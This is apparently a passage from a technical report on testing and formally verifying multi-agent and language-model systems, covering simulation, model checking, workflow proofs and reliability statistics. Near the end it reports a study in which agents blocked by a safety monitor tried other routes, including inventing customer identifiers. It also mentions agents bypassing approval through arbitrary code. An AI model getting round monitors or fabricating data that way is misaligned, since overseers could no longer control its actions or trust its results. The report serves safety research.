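Engineers must then check that the simulator follows the intended rules, because a programming error could look like emergent behaviour. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (Niazi, 2017) built such checks into the simulation with an additional layer of agents, and applied the approach to models of forest fires and wireless sensor networks. Tools that write simulators from a plain-language description can make this checking harder. *ABSClaw* (2026) points out that they mostly generate unconstrained code, which makes it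 difficult to inspect how the simulation schedules events and changes its state.

The next step is to calibrate the model. Some of its numbers may be unknown, such as how long a robot pauses when it meets another. Engineers adjust these numbers until the simulation matches measurements from the real system, such as the average delivery time. If the system does not exist yet, they have to use data from a similar one or make an informed guess.

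They then run the simulation many times, because a single run might be unusually good or bad. Even many runs can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs. Reid and colleagues therefore advise engineers to look for rare failures by deliberately disrupting the system, for example by cutting communications or adding a faulty agent. Engineers can also increase the number of agents gradually to look for a point where behaviour suddenly changes.

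Finally, modellers compare the model's results with data they did not use for calibration. Without this step, they know only that they could adjust the model to fit the calibration data.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Different rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose a delivery takes four minutes on an empty warehouse floor and an average of six minutes with 40 robots. One engineer assumes that robots wait for each other at junctions, so each robot adds the same delay, which must be three seconds to match the measured average. Another assumes that blocked robots take detours and cause congestion elsewhere, so the total delay grows with the square of the number of robots. This model can also produce the average delay of two minutes with 40 robots.

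The owner wants to know whether 80 robots could meet the ten-minute limit. The waiting model predicts a delay of four minutes and an average delivery time of eight. In the detour model, doubling the fleet quadruples the delay, so deliveries take an average of twelve minutes. Although both models fit the existing data perfectly, the larger fleet might meet the limit under the waiting model but would miss it under the detour model.

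Each engineer had one adjustable number and one measurement to match, so a perfect fit was almost guaranteed. More runs of either simulation would make its prediction more precise but would not show which model was right.

Further patterns can help to distinguish the two models if they are independent of the first. On a quiet shift with 20 robots, the waiting model predicts an average of five minutes and the detour model four and a half. Engineers can also check the robots' distance counters, because detours would increase the distance travelled and waiting would not. They have already set the adjustable number in each model to fit the first pattern, so changing it to match the new observations would spoil that fit. Ecologists call this use of several patterns pattern-oriented modelling.

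A second measurement adds almost nothing if it can be calculated from the first. If 40 robots each complete a delivery every six minutes, the fleet makes 400 deliveries an hour. Since both models match the first figure, they will also match the second.

Even a model that passes several independent tests can fail outside the range of the data. Suppose the waiting model correctly predicts delivery times and distances for fleets of 20, 30 and 40 robots. With 80, queues might become long enough to block neighbouring junctions, which never happened in the smaller fleets. The owner would have good reason to trust the model for 35 robots, but much less for 80.

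Darius and colleagues describe an experiment that raises the same problem. Larooij and Törnberg built a small social network of only language-model agents. It had no recommendation algorithm, yet the agents still formed opposing echo chambers like those on human social media. A simulation in which an algorithm promoted divisive posts could presumably produce echo chambers too. An operator who found them on a real platform therefore couldn't tell from that alone whether changing the algorithm would help.

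### Simulated people and counterparties

Language models make it much easier to imitate people and other companies' agents, because a developer can describe a person in a prompt instead of writing rules for every decision. But this also gives developers more ways to make a model fit the data. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) notes that the results can depend on the prompts, the simulated personalities, the agents' memory, the choice of language model and the connection to the environment. When the fit is poor, it is hard to tell whether the developer has chosen the wrong settings or built the wrong kind of model. The paper proposes exploring all the permitted settings of one design to find its best match to the data, then checking whether a different design does better.

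Developers should also test whether the language model improves the simulation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes comparing the simulation with one that uses simple rules. The language model passes if a statistical test shows that its improvement over the rules is greater than the smallest improvement that would matter. If further tests show that the improvement lies within a narrow range around zero, the language model is only "decorative complexity". Suppose simple rules correctly predict 70 per cent of customers' choices and an improvement of less than five percentage points would be useless. The language model would then have to predict clearly more than 75 per cent correctly to pass, however realistic its conversations seemed.

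Many studies have relied on weaker evidence. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), a study of simulated childhood aggression, cites Larooij and Törnberg's criticism that researchers often judge such simulations by superficial or subjective impressions. It also reports conflicting results on how closely language models resemble people. Some studies obtained reliable personality scores from the models with suitable prompts, but others found that the models' decisions differed systematically from people's and that larger models were no closer.

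Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, used a more demanding, two-stage method. They first looked for the features agents needed to reproduce human behaviour reported in two well-known psychology papers. In one case, people give up something of their own to punish someone who has wronged a third party, which signals that they are trustworthy. The agents reproduced this only if they had individual personalities and could reason about what others were thinking. In the second stage, they used the same agents to make predictions about new situations.

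The second stage matters because a language model's training data may include reports of famous experiments, and the model could be repeating their results. New predictions reduce this risk, but they can validate the agents only after someone has tested the predictions on people. Even successful predictions would mostly support using the agents to model similar social situations, and would be little evidence of how the agents might trade electricity.

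Other researchers rely less on the language model. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models make only strategic decisions, such as how to allocate funding, while fixed rules determine how the market works and how scores change. The study makes claims about general patterns, not exact values. This restriction is sensible while validation methods are still at an early stage, but a company setting a limit on its number of agents would need an actual figure.

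Seshadri and others made one of the few direct measurements of the error that simulated people introduce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that they compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a test for customer service agents. Changing the language model that played the customer altered the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations underestimated the agent's success with real users on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also asked more questions than real ones and were unusually polite.

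A nine-point difference could easily change which of two agents a company buys. The tests involved one agent and one customer, so they do not show how large the error would be in a group. The error might average out across many simulated customers, or it might grow, because the customers share the same unrealistic habits and the agents could adapt to them. This matters for federated systems, in which companies may have to test their own agents against imitations of other companies' agents.

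### The validity gap

All tests have a validity gap between what they measure and what happens in use, and the gap is wider for groups of agents. In 2026, Reid and colleagues attributed the wider gap partly to the difficulty of deciding where the system ends. A sandbox that contains a company's purchasing agents but not its suppliers cannot show how the suppliers will respond. Adding the suppliers raises the question of whether to include their other customers, who compete for the same goods.

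Counterparts can also adapt. Suppose a purchasing agent always offers $90 for a part and then agrees to split the difference. In simulation, the sellers ask for $100 and the agent pays $95. After deployment, the sellers notice the pattern and start asking for $120, so the price rises to $105. The agent has not changed, and the simulation may have represented the original sellers perfectly. Testing over a longer period would help only if the simulated sellers could learn as the real ones do.

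Engineers often have to test a smaller system than the one they will deploy, because the number of possible joint states grows rapidly with each additional agent and every configuration needs repeated runs. But a smaller group may behave in a qualitatively different way. For example, a trial with 1,000 of the household batteries would not show the growing swings that occur with 2,500.

Engineers also simplify the agents' tasks. In 2025, Reid and colleagues warned that an agent tested with only a few tools may struggle to choose among many in real use, and that neatly formatted inputs can hide its difficulty with messy ones. An agent may behave selfishly in a simple game but not in a complicated negotiation, or the other way round. The measurement may also mislead. For example, counting messages that express agreement would be a poor way to measure coordination, since agents can agree and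 still do incompatible things.

Adding detail to a simulation may make it look more like a real workplace but harder to match to any particular one, because each new feature brings more numbers to calibrate. A simple model with three well-measured quantities could predict delivery times better than a detailed model with thirty that are guessed.

Reid and colleagues suggest compensating with a safety factor. If a failure occurs in 2 per cent of simulated runs, a team with limited confidence in its simulation might multiply this by five and plan for a rate of 10 per cent. The factor should be larger when the real environment is more complex and the simulation less well tested. Using a factor encourages caution, but its size is a matter of judgement unless the team has compared earlier simulations with what later happened. It also offers no protection against a failure that never appeared in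 the simulation, because the estimated rate stays at zero whatever the factor.

Simulations are more reliable for finding possible failures than for ruling them out. If the real agents block a corridor in simulation, engineers can examine what caused the blockage and judge whether it could happen on the warehouse floor. If no blockage appears, they learn much less, because the agents may be safe, there may have been too few runs, or the model may be missing something.

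For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in increasingly realistic conditions. After simple simulations, an organisation would test the agents in a realistic but isolated sandbox, then run a small pilot in the real environment and continue monitoring after full deployment. At each stage, it would compare the results with those of the previous stage and investigate any discrepancy before going further. The pilot can mislead too, because organisations usually supervise it more closely than normal operations. People may quietly resolve misunderstandings between agents, and the failures may become visible only when those people return to other work.

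## How much can be proved about a system of many agents?

Simulation can only sample a system's possible runs, but model checking covers every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. The model has to be precise, however, and small enough for a computer to search.

### Searching the corridor

The warehouse corridor is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, and that one robot needs to cross eastwards and another westwards. Each robot has five local states: waiting outside, in cell 1, in cell 2, in cell 3, or out at the far end. A joint state gives the local states of both robots, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 joint states. The robots move one at a time, never reverse, and enter a cell only if it is empty. Whenever at least one robot can move, one of them does.

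Computer scientists often write such a model as a Kripke structure. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) define this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* as a set of states, the initial states among them, the permitted transitions, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. In the corridor, the label "same" might mark states in which both robots occupy one cell, and "across" might mark the state in which both have crossed.

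Engineers then write the requirements in temporal logic. In its linear version, G means "always" and F means "eventually". The safety requirement is G ¬same, meaning the robots never share a cell in any run. The liveness requirement is F across, meaning both robots eventually get through.

The checker starts from the state in which both robots are waiting outside. It lists every joint state that one move can produce, then every state that two moves can produce, and continues until it finds nothing new. In this corridor it reaches 19 of the 25 joint states. The other six are the three collisions and three states in which the robots would have had to pass through each other. No collision is reachable, so the safety formula holds in every run, however long.

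The liveness formula fails, and the checker produces a counterexample, a run that violates the formula. In this run, the eastbound robot enters cell 1, the westbound robot enters cell 3, and the eastbound robot moves to cell 2. Neither robot can ever move again. Engineers can replay these three moves to see which rule is missing.

If the model also includes the right-of-way rule and an endless supply of eastbound robots, the counterexample becomes a loop. The westbound robot enters, backs out for an eastbound one, and returns to an earlier state. These moves can repeat forever, so the checker has found an infinite run in which the westbound robot never crosses.

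Bounded model checking, as Ramani and colleagues describe it, looks only for counterexamples of a fixed length, k moves. The checker combines the initial states, the permitted moves and the violation into one logical formula, which has a solution exactly when a run of k moves can violate the requirement. For the blocked corridor, the formula has no solution for one or two moves but has one for three. The technique finds short failures quickly, but a search of up to 20 moves does not by itself rule out a failure on the twenty-first.

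### When the states multiply

A more realistic robot might have 50 local states, covering its position, direction and load. Three such robots have 50³ = 125,000 joint states, which a computer can search in moments. Ten robots have 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. A computer that examined a billion joint states a second would need about three years to search them all, and an eleventh robot would raise that to more than 150 years. This growth is called state explosion.

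Checkers rarely have to visit the states one by one. If the robots are interchangeable, a checker only needs to track how many are in each local state, which reduces the 10¹⁷ joint states of ten robots to about 63 billion. Symbolic methods use formulas to represent whole sets of states. For example, the formula "robot 1 is in cell 7" can cover more than 10¹⁵ joint states.

Abstraction removes details that should not affect the requirement. Suppose each robot's 50 local states are ten positions combined with five battery levels. Ignoring the batteries leaves ten local states per robot and 10¹⁰ joint states for the fleet. If the simplified model allows every move that the detailed one does, a safety proof for the simplified model also holds for the detailed one. But checking the simplified model may produce false alarms, such as a collision that could happen only if a robot moved with a flat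 battery.

These methods work well when the system has a structure they can exploit, but no known method works well for every system. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of formal methods for language-model agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) explain that the computation needed to check a single agent grows only polynomially with the size of its model. When several agents run together, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time in the worst case. Assume-guarantee reasoning can avoid building the joint model if someone can make the assumptions hold.

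### What agents know and what they can bring about

Temporal logic describes what happens, but engineers may also want to know whether an agent has enough information to act safely. Logics of knowledge add statements that an agent knows a fact, which here means that the fact is true in every reachable joint state that looks the same to that agent as the current one.

Suppose each corridor robot records only its own position. When the eastbound robot is in cell 1, the westbound robot might be in cell 2 or 3, waiting outside, or already across, so the eastbound robot does not know that the corridor is clear. In cell 3 it does know, because in every reachable joint state with the eastbound robot there, the westbound robot is either waiting outside or already across. This knowledge depends on the rules, so a newcomer that broke them could make it false.

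Strategic logics describe what agents can achieve. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), for example, can express that a group of agents can guarantee a result whatever the others do. The eastbound robot cannot guarantee on its own that it will cross, because the other robot might enter and stop, but the two can guarantee it together if one waits outside until the other has left. If a checker confirmed this, the designers would know that they could fix the blockage with a better rule, without changing the corridor.

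Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2017) presented MCMAS, an open-source checker for multi-agent systems. It uses symbolic techniques to check temporal, knowledge and strategic properties.

Strategic properties become much harder to check when agents see only part of the situation. If every agent sees everything, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the joint model, but that model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Checking a formula in ATL*, an extension that allows more complicated goals, can take doubly exponential time. If agents have partial information and remember everything they have observed, checking ATL formulas is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question correctly.

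Dantas and colleagues consider partial information with perfect memory the realistic case for language-model agents, because such agents do not observe each other's reasoning. But no real agent has unlimited memory, and the problem becomes decidable again if the model of the system limits memory. Solving it can still take a great deal of computation.

Working out what the agents should do is also hard. In 2002 Bernstein and others proved that when two or more agents share a goal, but each sees only part of the situation and has to follow its own plan, finding the best set of plans over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the best methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. A designer can still settle for a good enough plan and check it, which is a different and often easier task.

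### Any number of agents

Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every possible number of agents at once, because checking a system of 40 robots does not show what happens with 41. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that the number of agents stayed fixed during a run, an assumption that Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues removed in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2019).

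In this model, agents can join or leave at any moment. They all follow the same known template, although the method extends to a fixed number of different templates. There is no upper limit on the number of agents, but each run involves only finitely many. The designer writes requirements that apply to every agent, such as "for all x and y, x and y are never in the tunnel together".

Kouvaros and colleagues proved that no algorithm can check every open system, in which agents can join and leave. Their proof uses agents as the memory of a counter machine, a simple computer that stores a few whole numbers. Each number is represented by how many agents are in a particular state. It rises when a newly joined agent enters that state and falls when an agent leaves. Because agents can leave without warning, the machine is "lossy": its numbers may drop at any time. Mathematicians already knew that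 no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary lossy counter machine always halts from every starting state. A general checker for open systems could decide this, so no such checker can exist.

Restricting the systems makes the problem solvable. Kouvaros and colleagues gave a complete checking procedure for a class they call collective, in which an agent's next state depends on which actions the group performs, but not on how many agents perform them. If three robots perform actions a, b and a, the effect is the same as without the second a. The class includes some robot swarms but excludes the warehouse corridor, where one robot entering a cell is very different from two.

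To handle agents joining and leaving, the procedure gives every agent two extra local states, "not yet joined" and "gone". A run of the open system in which n agents join then corresponds to a run of a closed system that has n agents from the start. Engineers can apply existing parameterised methods to the closed system.

A second class, for systems in which one kind of action happens at a time, can represent agents competing for a shared resource. The general problem is still undecidable for this class, but some systems have a cutoff, which is a number of agents c such that a system of c agents satisfies a formula exactly when every larger system does. A cutoff exists when additional agents can only repeat behaviour that c agents already exhibit. Checking the systems with up to c agents is then enough to verify systems of every size.

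An agent that joins at the wrong time could invalidate the cutoff. The researchers proved that a cutoff still holds if new agents must wait to join until all agents take an action together, such as starting a new round. Their procedure sometimes returns no answer, but any answer it returns is correct.

Engineers have to prove that a cutoff exists, because extrapolating from a few sizes can be badly wrong. With the household batteries described earlier, checking every system of up to 1,999 batteries would reveal no fault, but with 2,000 the price swings no longer die away.

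Kouvaros and colleagues implemented their procedures in a tool, MCMAS-OP, and tried it on two small examples. In one, any number of robots move along a track with four positions, and their sensors can be wrong by one position. The robots should stop at position 2 or 3 and never enter position 4. The tool explored about 1.5 million states in 30 seconds and confirmed all three requirements, including that every robot always knows that no other robot will enter the forbidden position.

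The other example is a railway tunnel that holds one train at a time. A controller turns a light red when a train enters and green when it exits. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, for any number of trains, after examining only 45 states. It also showed that the light can stay red forever, because the controller never receives the exit signal if a train leaves the system while in the tunnel.

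The same failure could occur in the warehouse if a robot lost its network connection in the corridor. A test with a fixed set of working robots would miss this failure, because it happens only when an agent disappears. The researchers had expected this result, so the example shows that the tool works but not that it can find unexpected faults. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* still describes MCMAS-OP as experimental.

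The method also covers only part of what makes real systems open, because it allows for an unknown number of agents but requires a template describing how each type behaves. The warehouse owner would have to supply a template for the cleaning robot, even though another company wrote its program. The template could permit every move the robot is physically capable of. A safety proof would then hold for any cleaning robot, but few liveness properties could be proved, because the template would also allow the robot to park in the corridor.

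### A proof that met an industrial product

Aircraft collision avoidance better shows what formal verification can contribute to a real product. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the design of its successor, ACAS X, which is meant to prevent near misses. A near miss occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

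ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores. The developers modelled how aircraft are likely to climb, descend and turn, and a computer calculated which advice would best prevent near misses without disturbing pilots more than necessary. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined a version that combined two tables, one with about 700,000 points and the other with 38 million. In flight, the system interpolates between the points.

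Proving directly that each table entry was safe was infeasible, and no table could be perfect, because two aircraft that are already too close cannot avoid each other whatever their pilots do. The researchers therefore worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, proved them correct, and compared them with the table.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight towards each other at a combined speed of 1,000 knots. One pilot, who is flying level, receives the system's advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advice is safe only if the aircraft start more than about 1.6 nautical miles apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, that distance rises to about 3 nautical miles.

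Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas that describe such safe regions for any speeds, heights and advice of this kind. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no near miss can occur if every piece of advice meets the safety condition and the pilot follows the advice. A theorem prover checks a chain of logical steps, so it can cover infinitely many positions and speeds, which a state-by-state search could not.

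The proof assumes that ACAS X has the exact position and velocity of both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds, or three when the system strengthens earlier advice, and then accelerates at a specified minimum rate. During the delay, the model allows the pilot to accelerate up or down at as much as a third of gravity, even if this makes the situation worse.

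The comparison confirmed that parts of the table were safe under these assumptions. It also produced counterexamples in which following the table's advice could lead to a near miss, and the researchers passed these to the developers. Some mismatches were false alarms, because the analysis required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can issue new advice every second and might correct the earlier advice in time.

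*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) extended the proof to advice that is safe as long as suitable advice follows. The real system still conflicted with the theorem in some cases. The extension was particularly useful for preventive advice such as "do not climb", where it exposed unexpected behaviour.

This is quite a narrow result about several agents, because only one aircraft makes decisions. The 2015 proof does not cover an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system, or the advice that ACAS X gives when there are several intruders. The comparison also left out the adjustments that coordinate the advice of two equipped aircraft. Interactions outside the model can be fatal, as when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, an accident that Jeannin and colleagues recall. A proof about TCAS alone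 would not have ruled out that collision.

### Proofs around a language model

A large language model has no short list of rules that engineers could turn into local states. Recent work avoids the problem by proving properties of the software around the model. In AgentVerify, Dantas and colleagues represent the workflow as a system with a finite number of states and the language model within it as an oracle that can return any output. The checker must then show that the requirement holds whatever the oracle returns.

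The workflow in the company travel system described earlier might have steps for planning, human approval and payment. The language model may choose what to do next, but the software permits payment only after approval. To verify this, a checker follows every path through the workflow, records whether approval has occurred, and looks for any path that reaches payment without approval. If the workflow has 5,000 steps, there are at most 10,000 combinations of step and approval status to examine.

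A proof of this kind does not depend on how good the language model is. It remains valid if the company changes the model or an attacker manipulates the model's instructions, as long as the software enforces the workflow and the agent cannot forge the approval. The proof also requires the workflow to include every way the agent can act. If the agent can run arbitrary code on a computer that holds the company's payment details, it may be able to pay without going through the payment step.

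AgentProof, another tool in the survey, extracts workflow graphs from four widely used agent frameworks. Its developers checked 18 workflows and found that 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent violated a policy requiring human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. These figures suggest that simple, provable faults are common, but Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one small study.

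The workflow proof would not have stopped the agent that bought a ticket from the wrong airport, because the purchase followed all the permitted steps and a hurried manager might well have approved it. Liveness is also hard to prove. An oracle that can return anything can request another search every time, so nobody can prove that the booking ever finishes unless the software limits the number of attempts. Even with a limit, the proof may establish only that the workflow stops, perhaps with an error message and no ticket.

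Agents that share data can fail in ways that a proof about one workflow does not cover. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a flight agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds composing a reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the old date, although no component has malfunctioned.

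Database engineers have dealt with similar conflicts for decades. One solution is to lock the date so nobody can change it while the flight agent is working. Another is to check the date again before booking and start over if it has changed. Khan proved that his implementations of both methods prevent this stale-data error. He also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and verified a repair. The fault let one update silently overwrite another.

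In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, stale data affected 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three kinds of task. He designed the first and third to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in practice. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with one language model and 2.3 with another, while rechecking added about 8 per cent on one task and had no clear effect on the others.

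Unlike AgentVerify, Khan's framework assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. He acknowledges that deployed models do not normally do this. His claims apply fully only to systems that enforce repeatability by recording outputs and replaying them, as some commercial systems do.

### Writing the model and the formula

Formal verification has always needed experts to write the model and the requirements. Language models might take over some of this work, but they can write formulas that look correct but have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent. A specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer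 models may do much better, but a checker still cannot detect that a formula is the wrong one.

Ramani and colleagues tested the whole process in 2025. They asked GPT-5 to translate plans and their goals into a Kripke structure and a temporal formula, which a conventional checker used to decide whether each plan was valid. About 7 per cent of the translations were unusable. On the rest, the checker's verdict was right 95.9 per cent of the time. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

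The formal route was therefore less accurate on this test as well as slower. Its advantage is that an expert can inspect the model and formula, whereas GPT-5's direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But some of the generated models passed the checker without fully reflecting the plan's intent, so a proof gives little reason for confidence unless someone inspects the model.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and listed ten open problems, with translation among the most urgent. Scale is another, because the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds. Checks before deployment also require a finite, written workflow, but most deployed agents make up their plans as they go.

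The survey found particularly little research on groups of agents. It identified two verification studies relevant to multi-agent systems, AgentVerify and a study of robots sharing manufacturing tasks. Both reduced the system to a single automaton, and neither examined what a coalition of agents could force to happen. Collusion, cascading errors and misplaced trust between agents remained open problems. One person selected all the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed, so the field may be somewhat more advanced than the survey suggests.

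### From the model to the real system

A proof covers only the model of a system, and how serious this limitation is depends on how the model was made. AgentProof extracts its graph from the workflow software, so the main risks are that the extraction is faulty or that the graph omits some actions. Jeannin and colleagues found faults in the actual ACAS X table by comparing it with their theorem. Khan proved that the code of his shared-memory software matches his abstract model, given a few stated assumptions, such as that the programming language's locks work correctly. A Kripke structure that a language model wrote from a paragraph of English has no comparable link to the system.

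Defenders of formal methods can also reply that some proofs depend on very few assumptions about the world. The proof that robots cannot collide in the corridor assumes that sensors and brakes are reliable and that the controller keeps robots out of occupied cells. It holds even if a language model plans the routes badly. Engineers can test these assumptions separately and monitor them in use, which is far easier than testing every combination of routes.

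This reply is convincing for failures that a limit on actions can exclude. These include some of the worst, such as payments without approval, but may be a minority of all failures. Khan observes that existing catalogues of failures in groups of language-model agents mostly describe repeated steps, actions that do not match the agent's reasoning, and agents working at cross purposes. A workflow can provably limit repeated steps, but nobody has a formula for whether two agents have understood each other.

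Strict limits can also prevent agents from doing their work. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. The study used two fairly small language models, and no one has replicated its exact figures. A company can prove in advance that its agents will never issue a refund without checking the customer's identity, but it has to run the agents to find out how many customers get the refund they are owed.

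## How much testing would be enough?

A company that wants to know how often its agents wrongly refuse a refund has to run them and count the mistakes. Suppose it runs the group 50 times in a sandbox and finds none. A group that makes a mistake in 5 per cent of runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of producing the same result.

### How many clean runs

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

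n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its agents fail in no more than 1 per cent of runs, the company needs 299 runs without a failure. Its 50 failure-free runs rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and a plan that allows two failures needs 628. If engineers repair a fault during testing, they have changed the system, so strictly speaking they should restart the count.

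### One failure in a billion hours

Software that controls an aircraft may have to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single copy. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined several possible shortcuts. One was to remove bugs, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

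Another shortcut was to have three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But confirming that joint failures are this rare takes as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. Knight and Leveson had tested less reliable programs, running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

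Testing faster than real time can help if the system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could reach their target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. An aircraft controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

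### 271 million driverless miles

Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers provide a benchmark. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula and found that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

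Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars really caused 20 per cent fewer deaths, testers would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a difference. Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time.

Google's project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers without a driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, which implies about three such crashes over that distance, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

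These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body supported by US car insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and based its Waymo crash rate on 64 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

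The institute's study is limited because it included no freeway driving and because robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Empty cars alone would not explain why Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle. Overall, there is strong evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries on the city streets they use.

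The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, only about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. That rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

Waymo's miles include at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal report of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Testers could reasonably decide not to count this as a failure of the Waymo. If they did count it, the distance required to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles would rise from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

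Critics of the 2016 calculation object that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem argued that developers also have evidence from their design and earlier checks. Suppose a system either never fails or fails in 1 per cent of runs. If engineers are 90 per cent sure beforehand that it never fails, 299 runs without a failure reduce their doubt from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If they are only 50 per cent sure, the same runs leave a doubt of nearly 5 per cent. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after testing depends heavily on confidence before it.

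Mileage is also weaker evidence about a fleet than about individual cars. Suppose a network fault stopped 500 cars at once and blocked several streets. This would be one event with a common cause, and it might add no crashes to the record. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism by the safety researcher Phil Koopman, that aggregate safety figures can give too little weight to unusual incidents and traffic jams.

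### What a hundred agents add

A system of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), 161,700 groups of three and almost 4 million groups of four. Testing every pair separately with 299 runs would take about 1.5 million runs and would not reveal failures that occur only when three agents interact.

Running all 100 agents together includes every pair, but some pairs interact less often than others. Two warehouse robots based at opposite ends of the floor might meet once a month, so hundreds of short runs could pass without testing how they behave in the same corridor. If the 100 agents run only three different programs, there are only six kinds of pair to test, although copies of the same program may still behave differently if their memories or positions differ.

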